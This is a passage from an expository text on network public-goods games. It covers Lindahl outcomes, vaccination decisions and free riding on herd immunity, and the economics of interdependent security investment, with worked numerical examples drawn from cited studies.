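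Elliott and Golub (2018), in a working-paper version, illustrate this with three towns, X, Y and Z, that can each reduce pollution. Wind carries air pollution from X to Y and Z, and from Y to Z. A river carries water pollution from Z to X. Suppose one unit of reduction by Z is worth 2 units of effort to X, one by X is worth 0.5 to Y, and one by Y is worth 1.5 to Z. If Z contributes 1 unit, X can contribute 1.8 and still gain. Y then receives the equivalent of 0.9 and can contribute 0.8, which is worth 1.2 to Z. Each town therefore receives more than it contributes, even without counting what X's reduction is worth to Z.

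Towns can reach an agreement that benefits everyone only if they can pass on benefits in this way around a circle. Every such circle here includes both X and Z, so both must take part in the negotiations. Y may be dispensable if X and Z benefit each other enough. In a short summary of their paper, Elliott and Golub (2021) give an example with four people in which the only indispensable person is the one who provides the smallest marginal benefits, because every circle passes through that person.

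We can also apply the test to Ann, Ben and Cleo's row at δ = 1/4 with the benefit function 2√z. In that game the first unit pays for itself, so the assumption about costs fails at low levels of investment, but it holds at the profile with the highest welfare. There the matrix is:

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 3/2 | 0 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Cleo | 0 | 3/2 | 0 |

Its largest eigenvalue is exactly 1. The test does not work in this form when some people invest nothing. For example, the largest eigenvalue at the star's welfare optimum is 1/2, which would normally mean that everyone could gain by cutting back, but the leaves cannot cut back because they already invest nothing.

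### Lindahl outcomes

Many profiles can be Pareto efficient. A Lindahl outcome is one that people would reach if they could trade their benefits in a market. Each person pays every neighbour a personal price per unit of the neighbour's investment and receives payments for their own. At these prices, each person chooses the combination of investments they like best among those they can afford, and everyone's choices must agree on how much each person invests.

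Elliott and Golub prove that a profile in which somebody invests is a Lindahl outcome exactly when

x_i = Σ_j B_ij x_j

for everyone. At the combination i likes best, the prices match the rates at which i would trade their own effort for other people's. Measured in i's own effort, j's investment therefore costs i an amount B_ij x_j. Person i pays for all of this with x_i, so the two sides are equal.

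Under this equation, the list of investments is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue 1, so each person's investment is their eigenvector centrality. A person is central by this measure if they have strong links to other central people, and here a link is strong if the person benefits a lot through it at the margin. People who benefit a lot from big contributors therefore contribute a lot themselves.

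For the row of three, the Lindahl outcome compares with the earlier profiles as follows. Cleo's figures are the same as Ann's.

| | Ann invests | Ben invests | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.43 | 3.71 |
| Lindahl outcome | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 4.01 |
| Highest welfare | 0.68 | 2.72 | 1.65 | 0.78 | 4.08 |

In the Lindahl outcome, Ben would give 0.56 units in exchange for one more unit from either neighbour. His neighbours contribute 2.56 units in total, and 0.56 times that is the 1.44 units he contributes himself. All three people do better than in equilibrium, and together they recover most of the welfare lost there. Ben gains very little over equilibrium, but he is much better off than at the welfare maximum.

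Elliott and Golub also show that no group could make all its members better off by leaving a Lindahl outcome and making its own agreement, if everyone outside the group then invested nothing. The guarantee is weaker when the alternative is an equilibrium in which people already invest. In the Lindahl outcome on the star with logarithmic benefits, the hub invests 1.78, each leaf invests 1.54, and the hub's payoff is 2.60. If the leaves are already investing 1 each, the hub gets 3.22 without investing, so it has no reason to agree to the Lindahl outcome.

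Welfare in that Lindahl outcome is 8.15, well above either equilibrium but far below the maximum of 14.03. To reach the maximum, the hub would have to invest 9, and the leaves cannot compensate it through their own investments without raising costs. A subsidy could lead the hub to invest that amount.

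## Vaccination: free riding on other people's immunity

Vaccination is a yes-or-no investment. A person who gets vaccinated may have side effects or lose an afternoon, but becomes less likely to fall ill, and so do others. Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, worked out what happens if everyone considers only their own risk.

### Comparing two risks

Let r be the risk of harm from the vaccine divided by the risk of harm from the disease, as people perceive them. If we count the harm from one infection as 1, a vaccinated person loses r for certain, while an unvaccinated person loses 1 with probability π_p, the chance of ever catching the disease when a share p of the population is vaccinated. Vaccination is the better choice if π_p is greater than r. In the terms of the basic model, r is the cost c_i and π_p is the extra benefit from investing. Because π_p falls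 as more people get vaccinated, vaccinations are strategic substitutes.

A standard epidemic model gives π_p. People are susceptible at birth, may catch the disease, and are immune for life once they recover. The vaccine works perfectly, and people receive it before they are exposed to the disease. Births replace deaths, so the disease can persist. The reproduction number R is the average number of people that one infected person would infect if everyone were susceptible.

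When the number of cases is steady, each infected person infects exactly one other, so the susceptible share of the population must be 1/R. Since people die at the same rate whether or not they are susceptible, a share 1/R of each generation dies without ever catching the disease or getting vaccinated. A share 1 − p is unvaccinated, so an unvaccinated person escapes with probability 1/(R(1 − p)), and

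π_p = 1 − 1/(R(1 − p))

This reaches zero at p = 1 − 1/R, the eradication threshold. Above that threshold, the disease dies out because each case leads to fewer than one new case. This protection of the unvaccinated is called herd immunity.

In equilibrium the two risks are equal, π_p = r, which gives

p = 1 − 1/(R(1 − r))

With R = 4 and r = 0.1, 72.2 per cent of people get vaccinated, but eradication requires 75 per cent. Coverage stays below this threshold for any r above zero, because the chance of infection falls below r as coverage approaches the threshold. If r is 0.75 or more, nobody gets vaccinated, because the chance of infection is only 0.75 even without any vaccination.

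*Optimal vaccination choice, vaccination games, and rational exemption* (2009) proves a similar result, that eliminating a disease is impossible when families know about herd immunity, and suggests that limited information might explain why vaccination is sometimes universal.

Bauch and Earn concluded that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce coverage more for diseases that spread easily, such as measles and whooping cough. The formula gives this result for severe scares. If r jumps from 0.01 to 1, coverage falls to zero from 90 per cent at R = 10 and from about 50 per cent at R = 2. In a milder scare, with r rising from 0.01 to 0.4, coverage falls more at R = 2, by 33 points compared with 7 points at R = 10.

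### The cost of stopping short of the threshold

Below the threshold, the average cost per person is

rp + (1 − p)π_p = 1 − 1/R − (1 − r)p

Below the threshold, the average cost falls as p rises, for every r between 0 and 1. Above it, nobody catches the disease, so the average cost is rp, which rises with p. Welfare is therefore highest at the threshold, even when the vaccine is almost as harmful as the disease.

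A share 1/R of each generation always escapes infection without a vaccine, so each extra vaccination prevents exactly one infection. Society gains 1 − r from each extra vaccination, but the person deciding gains only π_p − r, which is zero in equilibrium. The table shows the results for R = 4, where the threshold is 75 per cent.

| r | Coverage in equilibrium | Share who catch the disease | Average cost in equilibrium | Average cost at the threshold |
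|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.7% | 0.3% | 0.010 | 0.0075 |
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 2.8% | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 75% | 0.750 | 0.600 |

As long as some people get vaccinated, the average cost in equilibrium is r, the same as if everybody did. Free riders avoid the cost of the vaccine but face an equal expected cost from the disease. At the threshold they would face no cost, so people would not stay there. The equilibrium cost is R/(R − 1) times the lowest possible cost, or a third higher at R = 4.

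Other models give different figures. Zhang and Kapoor (2025), in *Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion*, model a single epidemic in which people choose among precautions such as masks or staying at home, and measure welfare by the payoffs of those who avoid infection. They prove that the price of anarchy is at most e^R/R, which is 4.6 at R = 2.4, though the actual loss may be much smaller. Khan and Tanimoto (2025), in *A New Concept of optimal control for epidemic spreading by Vaccination*, find that the gap between equilibrium and optimum widens when immunity wears off faster.

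### Adding a contact network

Bauch and Earn assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, let the disease pass only between neighbours. If X_j is the probability that person j is infectious at a given moment, a susceptible person i becomes infected at a rate proportional to Σ_j g_ij X_j. The basic model has the same kind of sum over neighbours, but it adds up the benefits they provide rather than the dangers they pose.

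Let F_i be person i's infection rate divided by the death rate. Without a vaccine, i catches the disease at some point in life with probability F_i/(1 + F_i). Everyone gets vaccinated with the same probability p, and in equilibrium the average of these lifetime risks equals r.

On a regular network, where everyone has d neighbours, F is the same for all. The number of cases is steady when 1 + F = R(1 − p), where R is now d times the average number of infections that an infected person would pass along one link. The lifetime risk F/(1 + F) is then 1 − 1/(R(1 − p)) as before, so coverage is again

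p = 1 − 1/(R(1 − r))

On such networks only the number of neighbours matters, not who they are. This is partly because the equations simplify by treating infections of neighbours as independent events. In reality, someone who has just caught a disease from a neighbour has one fewer neighbour left to infect.

Coverage changes when some people have many more contacts than others. In one of Tjikundi and Broom's examples, 20 people have five contacts each and five people have 20 each, with every link running between the two groups. The average is eight contacts. At the paper's transmission rate, eradication requires 70 per cent coverage, compared with 62.5 per cent if everyone had eight contacts, because the well-connected people keep the disease going. But vaccination stops at a slightly lower relative risk, r = 0.61 instead of 0.63, because most people have few contacts and their lower risk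 of infection pulls down the average.

Tjikundi and Broom found the same pattern when they compared each real network with an evenly mixed population of the same average degree. Coverage is higher in the real network when r is low, but lower once r passes a crossover point.

| Network | People | Average degree | Standard deviation of degree, relative to the average | Crossover at r of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
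| Village in Malawi | 86 | 8.2 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Primary school, first day | 236 | 50.0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Conference | 403 | 47.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 43.7 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

In the Malawi village, nobody gets vaccinated once r reaches 0.59, compared with 0.64 in the evenly mixed population. In the school, where pupils have about 50 contacts each, vaccination continues until r is above 0.9, and the results for the real network hardly differ from those for the evenly mixed one. The first three networks record face-to-face contacts, but Facebook friends may never meet, so the last result applies to uneven networks in general, not to the spread of a particular disease.

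The model's main limitation is that people respond to the average risk rather than the risk from their own contacts. Tjikundi and Broom think this is often reasonable, because people may know how common a disease is without working out their own exposure. They leave the alternative for later work, but the two-group example shows how much it can matter. Suppose r is 0.7. If nobody is vaccinated, the average risk is 0.61, so nobody wants the vaccine. But people with 20 contacts have a risk of 0.79, and those with five have a risk of 0.57. If people responded to their own risk, about 54 per cent of the well-connected group would get vaccinated in equilibrium, which is fewer than three people out of 25. The risk for the 20 with five contacts would then fall from 0.57 to 0.35.

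### How contagion differs from sharing

In Galeotti and colleagues' version of the best-shot game, people with many contacts free ride, because each contact might invest and none can harm them. In an epidemic, by contrast, people with many contacts have the most reason to get vaccinated, because each contact might infect them unless that contact is vaccinated.

Protection also extends beyond direct neighbours, as in the virus inoculation game, a related model of computer security. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo, in their row, each have a 10 per cent chance of catching flu from outside, and flu passes along a link half the time. With nobody vaccinated, Cleo's risk is 16.5 per cent. Vaccinating only Ben would reduce it to 10 per cent. Vaccinating only Ann would reduce it to 14.5 per cent. Ann and Cleo never meet, but Ann could no longer infect Cleo through Ben. In the basic model, Cleo's payoff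 would not depend on Ann's investment.

*The Vaccination Game* (2005) points out that an imperfect vaccine can even make people's vaccinations complements rather than substitutes. For example, a vaccine might lower the chance of infection at each exposure from a half to a quarter. Someone with ten exposures will almost certainly catch the disease without the vaccine and has a 94 per cent chance of catching it even with it, so the vaccine lowers the risk by less than 6 percentage points. If other people's vaccinations reduce the number of exposures to two, the vaccine lowers the risk from 75 to 44 per cent, or by 31 points. If they eliminate all exposures, the vaccine has no benefit. As more people get vaccinated, the incentive to do the same therefore first rises and then falls, as with the S-shaped benefits in the yes-or-no game, and high and low coverage can both be self-sustaining.

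People can also protect themselves by meeting fewer others. *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026) models a single epidemic in which people choose how much to socialise and how much to seek vaccination. In equilibrium, they seek vaccination until a cut-off time and then stop. They continue for longer if they take the number of infections in the population into account.

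### Imitation and beliefs

Few people could calculate π_p. Many models assume instead that people copy others who seem to have done well. After each flu season, person i compares their own payoff U_i with the payoff U_j of a random neighbour and copies the neighbour's choice with probability

1/(1 + exp(−K(U_j − U_i)))

K measures how strongly people react to the difference in payoffs. With K = 1 and a vaccination cost of 0.1, a vaccinated person has a 0.52 probability of copying an unvaccinated neighbour who stayed healthy and a 0.29 probability of copying one who fell ill, so chance plays a large part in these decisions. People also compare outcomes rather than risks, so an unvaccinated person who was lucky enough to stay healthy may attract imitators even if most unvaccinated people fall ill.

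*Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (Xin, Gerberry and Just, 2018) reports that earlier imitation models never did better than the self-interested equilibrium and sometimes did worse. It finds that these results depend on the formula used for imitation, and that a different formula can bring coverage close to the optimum.

Imitation may help explain why coverage recovers so slowly after a scare. Bauch and Earn predicted that coverage would be hard to restore even if people came to see the vaccine as much safer. *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025) reports that uptake of the whooping cough vaccine in England and Wales fell to 30 per cent in 1978 and took until 1992 to reach 91 per cent. In the paper's simulations with an imperfect vaccine, coverage collapses when the cost of vaccination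 rises above some level and recovers only after the cost has fallen well below that level, a pattern called hysteresis. Coverage stays low until then because many vaccinated people also fall ill in a large epidemic, so few others copy them.

Fu and colleagues then placed 2,500 people on a grid and gave 50 of them, or 2 per cent, a fixed belief that vaccination costs 0.1 more than it does. High coverage collapsed at less than half the previous cost, because people without this belief copied their unvaccinated neighbours. The assumed error is large, since the true cost in some of these simulations was only 0.01. When people could copy beliefs as well as choices, coverage was only slightly more fragile than without such beliefs. Half the population started averse to the vaccine, but the averse share ended at no more than about 6 per cent.

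Support from like-minded people can also stabilise vaccination. *Evolutionary vaccination dynamics under higher-order reinforcement pressure* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 10,000 people who learn in groups of three. One person considers copying a second while a third looks on. If the onlooker has made the same choice as the learner, the learner's chance of switching is multiplied by α, a number between 0 and 1. Coverage on a grid was highest at α = 0.05, when such support makes people twenty times less likely to switch. Vaccinated people then formed clusters that blocked the disease, and at a vaccination cost of 0.05 everyone got vaccinated, though this took a few thousand seasons. In a population without a grid, a higher α reduced coverage. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their copying rule against real decisions about flu vaccination.

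False beliefs about r can raise the average cost far more than free riding does. If R is 4 and the true r is 0.001, but people believe it is 0.1, coverage will be 72.2 per cent and the true average cost will be 0.0285, nearly all of it from infections. If self-interested people knew the true r, the average cost would be 0.001, compared with 0.00075 at the optimum. Free riding therefore accounts for 0.00025 of the loss relative to the optimum, and misperception for 0.0275.

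### Free riding in the laboratory

All these models assume that people are less willing to get vaccinated when others get vaccinated. Ibuka, Li and colleagues tested this in *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* (2014) with 269 students at Rutgers University in the United States. The students played 24 rounds in groups of eight to ten, with points worth up to ten dollars in total. In each round they could buy a flu vaccine for 20 or 60 points. The vaccine halved their chance of infection, which also depended on how many others bought it. Unvaccinated players who were infected lost between 100 and 400 points. After each round, players learned how many people had bought the vaccine and how many had fallen ill.

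Players bought the vaccine 53 per cent of the time. The probability of buying fell by 19 percentage points as the share of other players who had bought it in the previous round rose from zero to one. This decline appeared whether the vaccine was cheap or expensive and whether the flu was mild or severe. Players who had caught the flu in earlier rounds were more likely to buy, although past infections did not change the risk.

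This is evidence of weak free riding. In a group of ten with a high risk of infection, the best choice for every type of player is to buy if at most six others do and not to buy if eight or nine do. If players cared only about points and expected others to repeat their choices, their probability of buying would drop from 100 per cent to zero. In high-risk rounds, the estimated probability dropped from 83 to 57 per cent. The drop may have been smaller partly because some players did not expect others to repeat their choices.

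Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, used Bauch and Earn's formula for the risk of infection in an experiment with 384 students in Hong Kong. In each of 20 rounds, the students formed new groups of eight and decided whether to buy a "shield" against "turning red". Because of this neutral wording, attitudes to real vaccines probably had little effect on their choices. Each student began a round with 80 units, and the shield cost 5. In the table, r is the shield's price divided by the loss from infection, and the predictions come from the equilibrium in which everyone buys with the same probability.

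| R | r | Shields needed for herd immunity | Average number bought: predicted, observed | Groups reaching herd immunity: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 4 | 0, 1.9 | 0%, 9% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 4 | 4.2, 4.4 | 68%, 79% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 6 | 5.4, 4.8 | 50%, 33% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 6 | 7.1, 5.9 | 95%, 67% |

People bought more shields when infection was more costly or more likely, but their purchases varied less than predicted. In the first version a shield cost more than the largest possible expected loss, and students still bought one 24 per cent of the time. In the last version they bought fewer than was in their own interest. Concern for others could explain why they bought too many in the first version, but not why they bought too few in the last.

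Lim and Zhang conclude that voluntary vaccination can come close to eliminating a disease if the benefit is large enough. In three of the four versions of their game, a group is in equilibrium when exactly the required number of people buy the vaccine, since each buyer knows that herd immunity would fail without them. Large populations lack this advantage, because one person's decision in a city of a million makes almost no difference to coverage.

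### Motives outside the laboratory

Ibuka and colleagues cite surveys in which some people describe free riding. In one, parents said they would be less likely to vaccinate their children if most of the children's contacts were vaccinated. But these answers were about hypothetical situations. Ibuka and colleagues also cite field studies in which demand for vaccines rose with the number of cases. People who respond this way will be less inclined to get vaccinated when vaccination makes a disease rare, even if they never think about relying on others.

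People who refuse a vaccine mostly give reasons other than free riding. Tjikundi and Broom summarise a study of parents in which the four main reasons were religious concerns, philosophical concerns, worries about safety and insufficient knowledge. An analysis of German social media posts about COVID-19 vaccines found six reasons, including mistrust of institutions, health concerns and a low perceived risk of catching the disease. Only the low perceived risk could reflect free riding, and it could equally be a mistake about the risk. Free riding may be more common than these lists suggest, since few people like to admit to it. *Predictors and motives for mask-wearing behavior and vaccination intention* lists higher age, fear of the disease and belief that the vaccine is safe among the factors associated with wanting a vaccine. All three are consistent with people weighing their own risks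 from the disease and the vaccine.

Other people's vaccinations can also encourage someone to get vaccinated rather than free ride. *Does social influence affect COVID-19 vaccination intention among the unvaccinated?* suggests that seeing others get vaccinated may reassure people who worry about the side effects of a new vaccine. In the model, high coverage then lowers the perceived r as well as the chance of infection. Galizzi, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions*, regard the effect of announcing high coverage as ambiguous, because some people will want to join the majority and others will feel safe enough to remain unvaccinated.

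Field data do not easily separate free riding from the effect of social norms. Neighbours share doctors, news and beliefs, so they may make similar vaccination decisions even if nobody influences anybody else. Similar decisions among neighbours therefore neither rule out free riding nor establish a social norm.

Altruism could close much of the gap in theory. Suppose people give a stranger's infection a weight a relative to their own. Since each vaccination prevents one infection, getting vaccinated is worthwhile if

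π_p + a(1 − π_p) > r

Just below the threshold, π_p is almost zero, so people keep getting vaccinated until the threshold is reached if a is at least r. With r = 0.01, they need only care one per cent as much about a stranger's illness as about their own. They must also know that their vaccination protects others, including people they will never meet. This matters most for the young, who spread much of the flu but seldom suffer severely from it, as Li, Taylor and colleagues (2016) note in *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives*.

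Messages that appeal to this motive have had mixed results. *Lessons from COVID-19 for behavioural and communication interventions to enhance vaccine uptake* reports that information about herd immunity made people more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine, especially when combined with empathy for vulnerable people. But *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination across countries* tested appeals to protect one's family, one's community or one's own life and found little effect. *Motivational effectiveness of prosocial public health messaging to reduce respiratory infection risk* combined 19 randomised trials on other precautions, such as masks and distancing. Appeals to protect loved ones raised people's intentions by only 0.09 standard deviations, about the same as appeals to self-interest. None of the trials that measured actual behaviour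 met the criteria for inclusion.

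## Security: why people may protect themselves too little or too much

Many security measures stop only part of the danger, whereas a vaccine works against an infection no matter who passes it on. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose an aircraft to a bag from another airline. *Interdependent security implications for homeland security policy and other areas* (Brookings) gives the example of Pan Am flight 103, which was blown up over Scotland in 1988 by a bomb in a bag that had begun its journey with a different airline.

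Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, start from airline security and compare it with computer security, fire protection, vaccination, bankruptcy and theft. They find that if everyone is alike, there are two equilibria for a wide range of costs and risks, one where everyone invests in protection and one where nobody does.

Take eleven firms with linked computers. Each has a 20 per cent chance of a direct attack, and an infection costs it 100. Protection stops direct attacks but nothing that arrives from another firm, and each unprotected firm infects any given other firm with probability 0.1. If m of the other firms are unprotected, protection is worth

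100 × 0.2 × 0.9^m

to a firm, because it makes a difference only if none of those m firms would have infected it anyway. This comes to 20 if all the others have protection and 7 if none do. If protection costs 10, both outcomes are equilibria. Each firm loses 10 if they all buy protection, and 72 on average if none do.

The firms' investments are complements, so free riding does not explain why they stay unprotected. With 50 unprotected neighbours instead of ten, protection would be worth only 0.1. Kunreuther and Heal point out that the incentive to invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected agents grows. The incentive does not vanish for airlines, because a bomb explodes only once, while a virus can spread from one computer to all the others.

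### Weak and strong protection

Whether security investments are complements or substitutes depends on how much infection the protection prevents. In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) compares strong and weak protection in a large random network. In one example, people have ten neighbours on average, and an unprotected person has a 1 per cent chance of direct infection and a 50 per cent chance of catching the virus from each infected neighbour. Strong protection prevents all infection. Weak protection prevents direct infection but only cuts the chance from each infected neighbour to 10 per cent.

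Lelarge's formulas give the following gains from protection, in percentage points off a person's chance of infection:

| Share of people protected | Strong protection | Weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 36 |
| 50% | 89 | 45 |
| 85% | 4 | 54 |
| 95% | 1 | 48 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With strong protection, the gain from adopting it falls as more people do so, and people free ride as in the vaccination model. With weak protection, the gain first rises and then falls, as with an imperfect vaccine. Someone with weak protection still has a 63 per cent chance of infection if nobody else has protection.

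Suppose weak protection costs 40 per cent of the loss from an infection. If nobody has it, nobody wants it, because the expected gain is only 36 per cent of that loss. Once about a quarter of people have it, the gain exceeds 40 per cent and others join in until about 97 per cent are protected. Lelarge calls the share needed to start this process a critical mass. Including the cost of protection, the average person loses the equivalent of 0.99 infections in the equilibrium where nobody is protected and 0.55 in the one where most people are. Even the better equilibrium is inefficient, because the few people who remain unprotected ignore the risk they pose to others.

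### The inoculation game

Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy (2005) study strong protection on a network of any shape. Each of n people either installs anti-virus software at cost c or risks a loss L. A virus starts at a random person and spreads along links until protected people stop it.

The protected people divide the rest of the network into separate groups. If a group has k members, the virus starts in it with probability k/n and then infects everyone there. An unprotected member therefore expects to lose kL/n, and wants protection if this is more than c. Total loss is

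c × (number of people protected) + (L/n) Σ k²

where the sum runs over the groups. The square is there because a larger group is both more likely to be hit and has more people to infect.

Take a star with a hub and four leaves, a protection cost of 0.3 and an infection loss of 1. Someone who can catch the virus only directly expects to lose 0.2 and does not want protection. Someone with even one unprotected neighbour expects to lose at least 0.4 and does. The game has two equilibria:

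| Who has protection | Hub's loss | Each leaf's loss | Expected infections | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub only | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| All four leaves | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The hub-only equilibrium is also the best possible outcome. Judging security by the number of infections would favour the leaves-only equilibrium, which has a quarter as many. But its total loss is higher, because avoiding 0.6 infections takes three extra purchases, which together cost 0.9.

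The difference can be far larger. Aspnes and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy, here the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible loss, grows in proportion to n in the worst case. In a star of 100 people with c = 0.995 and L = 1, for example, the total loss is 1.985 if only the hub has protection. If only one leaf has it, the other 99 people form a single group, and each expects to lose 0.99. That is just below the cost of protection, so this is an equilibrium too. Its total loss is about 99, roughly 50 times as high, even though one person buys protection in both cases.

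The ratio cannot exceed n, because in equilibrium each person loses at most the smaller of c and L, and the total loss is at least that much even in the best outcome.

*Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (2023) contrasts individual users, who may find anti-virus software too expensive, with a network administrator, who would install it at key points. Aspnes and colleagues prove that finding the points that minimise total loss is NP-hard, but they give a fast algorithm whose total loss is at most O(log² n) times the minimum, where n is the number of nodes in the network.

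### Too much protection in one place because of too little in another

Someone may also choose how much to spend on security. In Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, person i's investment x_i is the probability of being immune, and c_i(x_i) is the cost of reaching it. The cost rises ever more steeply. One person, chosen at random, is exposed to an infection, which spreads through everyone who is not immune. If an infection counts as a loss of 1, the payoff is

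U_i = 1 − (1 − x_i)P_i − c_i(x_i)

Here P_i is the probability that the infection reaches i, which depends only on other people's investments. Acemoglu and colleagues then separate out what i does to each other person j:

P_j = (chance that the infection reaches j without passing through i) + (1 − x_i)Q_ji

Q_ji is the chance that the infection can reach j only through i, given that i is not immune. The last term is the externality, the part of j's risk that i controls.

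A self-interested person invests until the marginal cost c_i′(x_i) equals P_i. A planner who took everyone else's investments as given would have i continue until

c_i′(x_i) = P_i + Σ_{j≠i} (1 − x_j)Q_ji

The extra term is never negative, so each person invests too little *given what the others invest*. Some people may still invest more in equilibrium than they would at the optimum, because investments are substitutes here. If one person invests too little, others face more risk and may invest more in response. Acemoglu and colleagues report that earlier work usually presumed that everyone invests too little in equilibrium.

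This happens to Ann and Cleo. Let each of the three people in the row pay x_i² for immunity x_i:

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Total investment | Expected infections | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 1.74 |
| Highest welfare | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 0.75 | 1.60 |

Ben should invest more than twice as much as he does, because he stands between the other two. Since he doesn't, Ann and Cleo invest too much. Total investment is still too low, and there are almost twice as many infections as at the optimum.

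*Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013), an earlier working paper, gives a more extreme example, in which the equilibrium has *fewer* infections than the optimum. In equilibrium, the hub of a star with four leaves is immune with probability 0.2 and the leaves are fully immune, whereas at the optimum the reverse holds. The example does not work with the cost function printed in the paper, because a leaf would do better with an investment of about 0.45 than with full immunity. The published article omits the example.

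A small change to the costs repairs it. The marginal cost is now x up to x = 0.2 and 0.16 + 0.2x after that. When the leaves are immune, the hub's only risk is a direct hit, with probability 0.2, so it invests 0.2. Each leaf then faces a risk of 0.2 from a direct hit and 0.16 from the hub, which together equal the marginal cost of full immunity, 0.36. This equilibrium has fewer expected infections than the optimum (0.16 compared with 0.64) but a higher total loss (1.156 compared with 0.964). As in the inoculation game, the optimum is also an equilibrium, so the hub and the leaves could simply have settled into the wrong roles.

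### Who invests and who should

Acemoglu and colleagues describe these roles in terms of gatekeepers. A person is a gatekeeper between two others if every route between them passes through that person. In equilibrium, a person's investment depends on how well gatekeepers shield them from the rest of the network, but the amount they should invest depends mainly on how many pairs of people they are a gatekeeper between.

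The person who invests most in equilibrium may differ from the one whose investment would rise most at the optimum. Suppose a go-between is linked to two hubs, each with three leaves. If the marginal cost of immunity rises very steeply, everyone invests a similar small amount in equilibrium. The go-between invests slightly more than the others because infections from both sides reach it most easily. At the optimum, the hubs would invest about 5.9 times as much as in equilibrium, the go-between 5.4 times and the leaves 1.9 times. The hubs' investment rises most because they also separate their own leaves from one another.

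More links elsewhere in a network can even make a person safer. La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, studies large populations in which attackers strike some agents directly and then use them to reach their neighbours, as when malware sends itself to everyone in a victim's address book. La finds that an agent with a given number of neighbours suffers fewer attacks when the network as a whole becomes better connected, both in equilibrium and at the optimum.

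### When under-investment is certain

Acemoglu and colleagues give three sets of conditions that rule out these reversals, though they do not all guarantee the same thing.

If the marginal cost of immunity rises steeply enough, everyone under-invests. Investments are then so small that they hardly affect other people's risks, and the direct effect of ignoring the externality dominates. In Ann's row, raising the cost from x² to 1.5x² is enough. Ann and Cleo then each invest 0.25 in equilibrium and 0.29 at the optimum, while Ben invests 0.28 in equilibrium and 0.54 at the optimum.

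People also always under-invest on networks where everyone's position is the same, such as circles and complete networks, provided that costs are equal and everyone invests the same amount. If they invested more in equilibrium than at the optimum, they would all face less risk than at the optimum. Self-interest would then not lead them to invest more than is optimal, so this cannot happen.

The 2013 paper shows that trees have at least as many infections in equilibrium as at the optimum if c_i′(x_i)(1 − x_i) rises with x_i. Since people invest until c_i′(x_i) equals their risk P_i, this product is their probability of infection after investing. If it rises with x_i, someone who faces more danger invests more but is still more likely to be infected than before. The star violates this condition. When a leaf's risk rises from 0.2 to 0.36, its investment jumps from 0.2 to 1 and its probability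 of infection falls from 0.16 to zero.

### Attackers who choose their target

When an attacker can choose targets, one person's protection harms the neighbours as well as helping them. A burglar who sees an alarm can go next door, whereas a virus may spread without choosing its targets. Acemoglu and colleagues trace this idea to a 1992 article by David de Meza and J. R. Gould on private decisions to enforce property rights.

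In this version, an attacker sees everyone's investments and chooses the probability φ_i of attacking each person i. The attacker's payoff rises with the number of infections and falls by (θ/2)φ_i² for each person i. A high θ makes concentrating on one target less worthwhile, so the attack stays close to random.

In this example, two linked people each have a marginal cost of immunity of x/(2(1 − x)), and θ is 1/12. If one of them raises their investment by 0.01, the attacker becomes 3 percentage points less likely to pick them and 3 percentage points more likely to pick the other. The loss in the table is the probability of infection plus the cost of immunity.

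| | Investment by each person | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with a random attack | 0.59 | 0.441 |
| Highest welfare | 0.63 | 0.436 |
| Equilibrium with an attacker who chooses | 0.71 | 0.453 |

(The paper gives 0.66 for the last equilibrium, but the printed cost functions lead to 0.71.) Each person invests to become a less attractive target than the other, but neither succeeds because both do the same. They have fewer infections than at the optimum, but spend more on the extra protection than it is worth. If θ is 1 instead of 1/12, each invests 0.60 and both under-invest again. On complete networks, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that people always under-invest when θ is at least 1 and, under a further condition on costs, over-invest when θ is low enough.

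If attacking costs the attacker nothing, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose two unlinked people face an attacker who always picks the weaker one. If they invest equally, either can escape the attack by investing slightly more. If they invest different amounts, the better-protected one can save money by cutting back a little.

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) studies many defenders who are each responsible for one or more targets, such as the operators of different parts of a power grid. In its simplest model, the targets are independent and the attacker strikes the one least likely to be protected. Suppose ten firms have one target each, full protection costs each firm 4, and a successful attack costs its victim 10. The only equilibrium is for every firm to protect itself fully, at a total cost of 40, because a firm that did less would be the one attacked.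 If no firm had protection, the total loss would be 10, because only one firm would be attacked.

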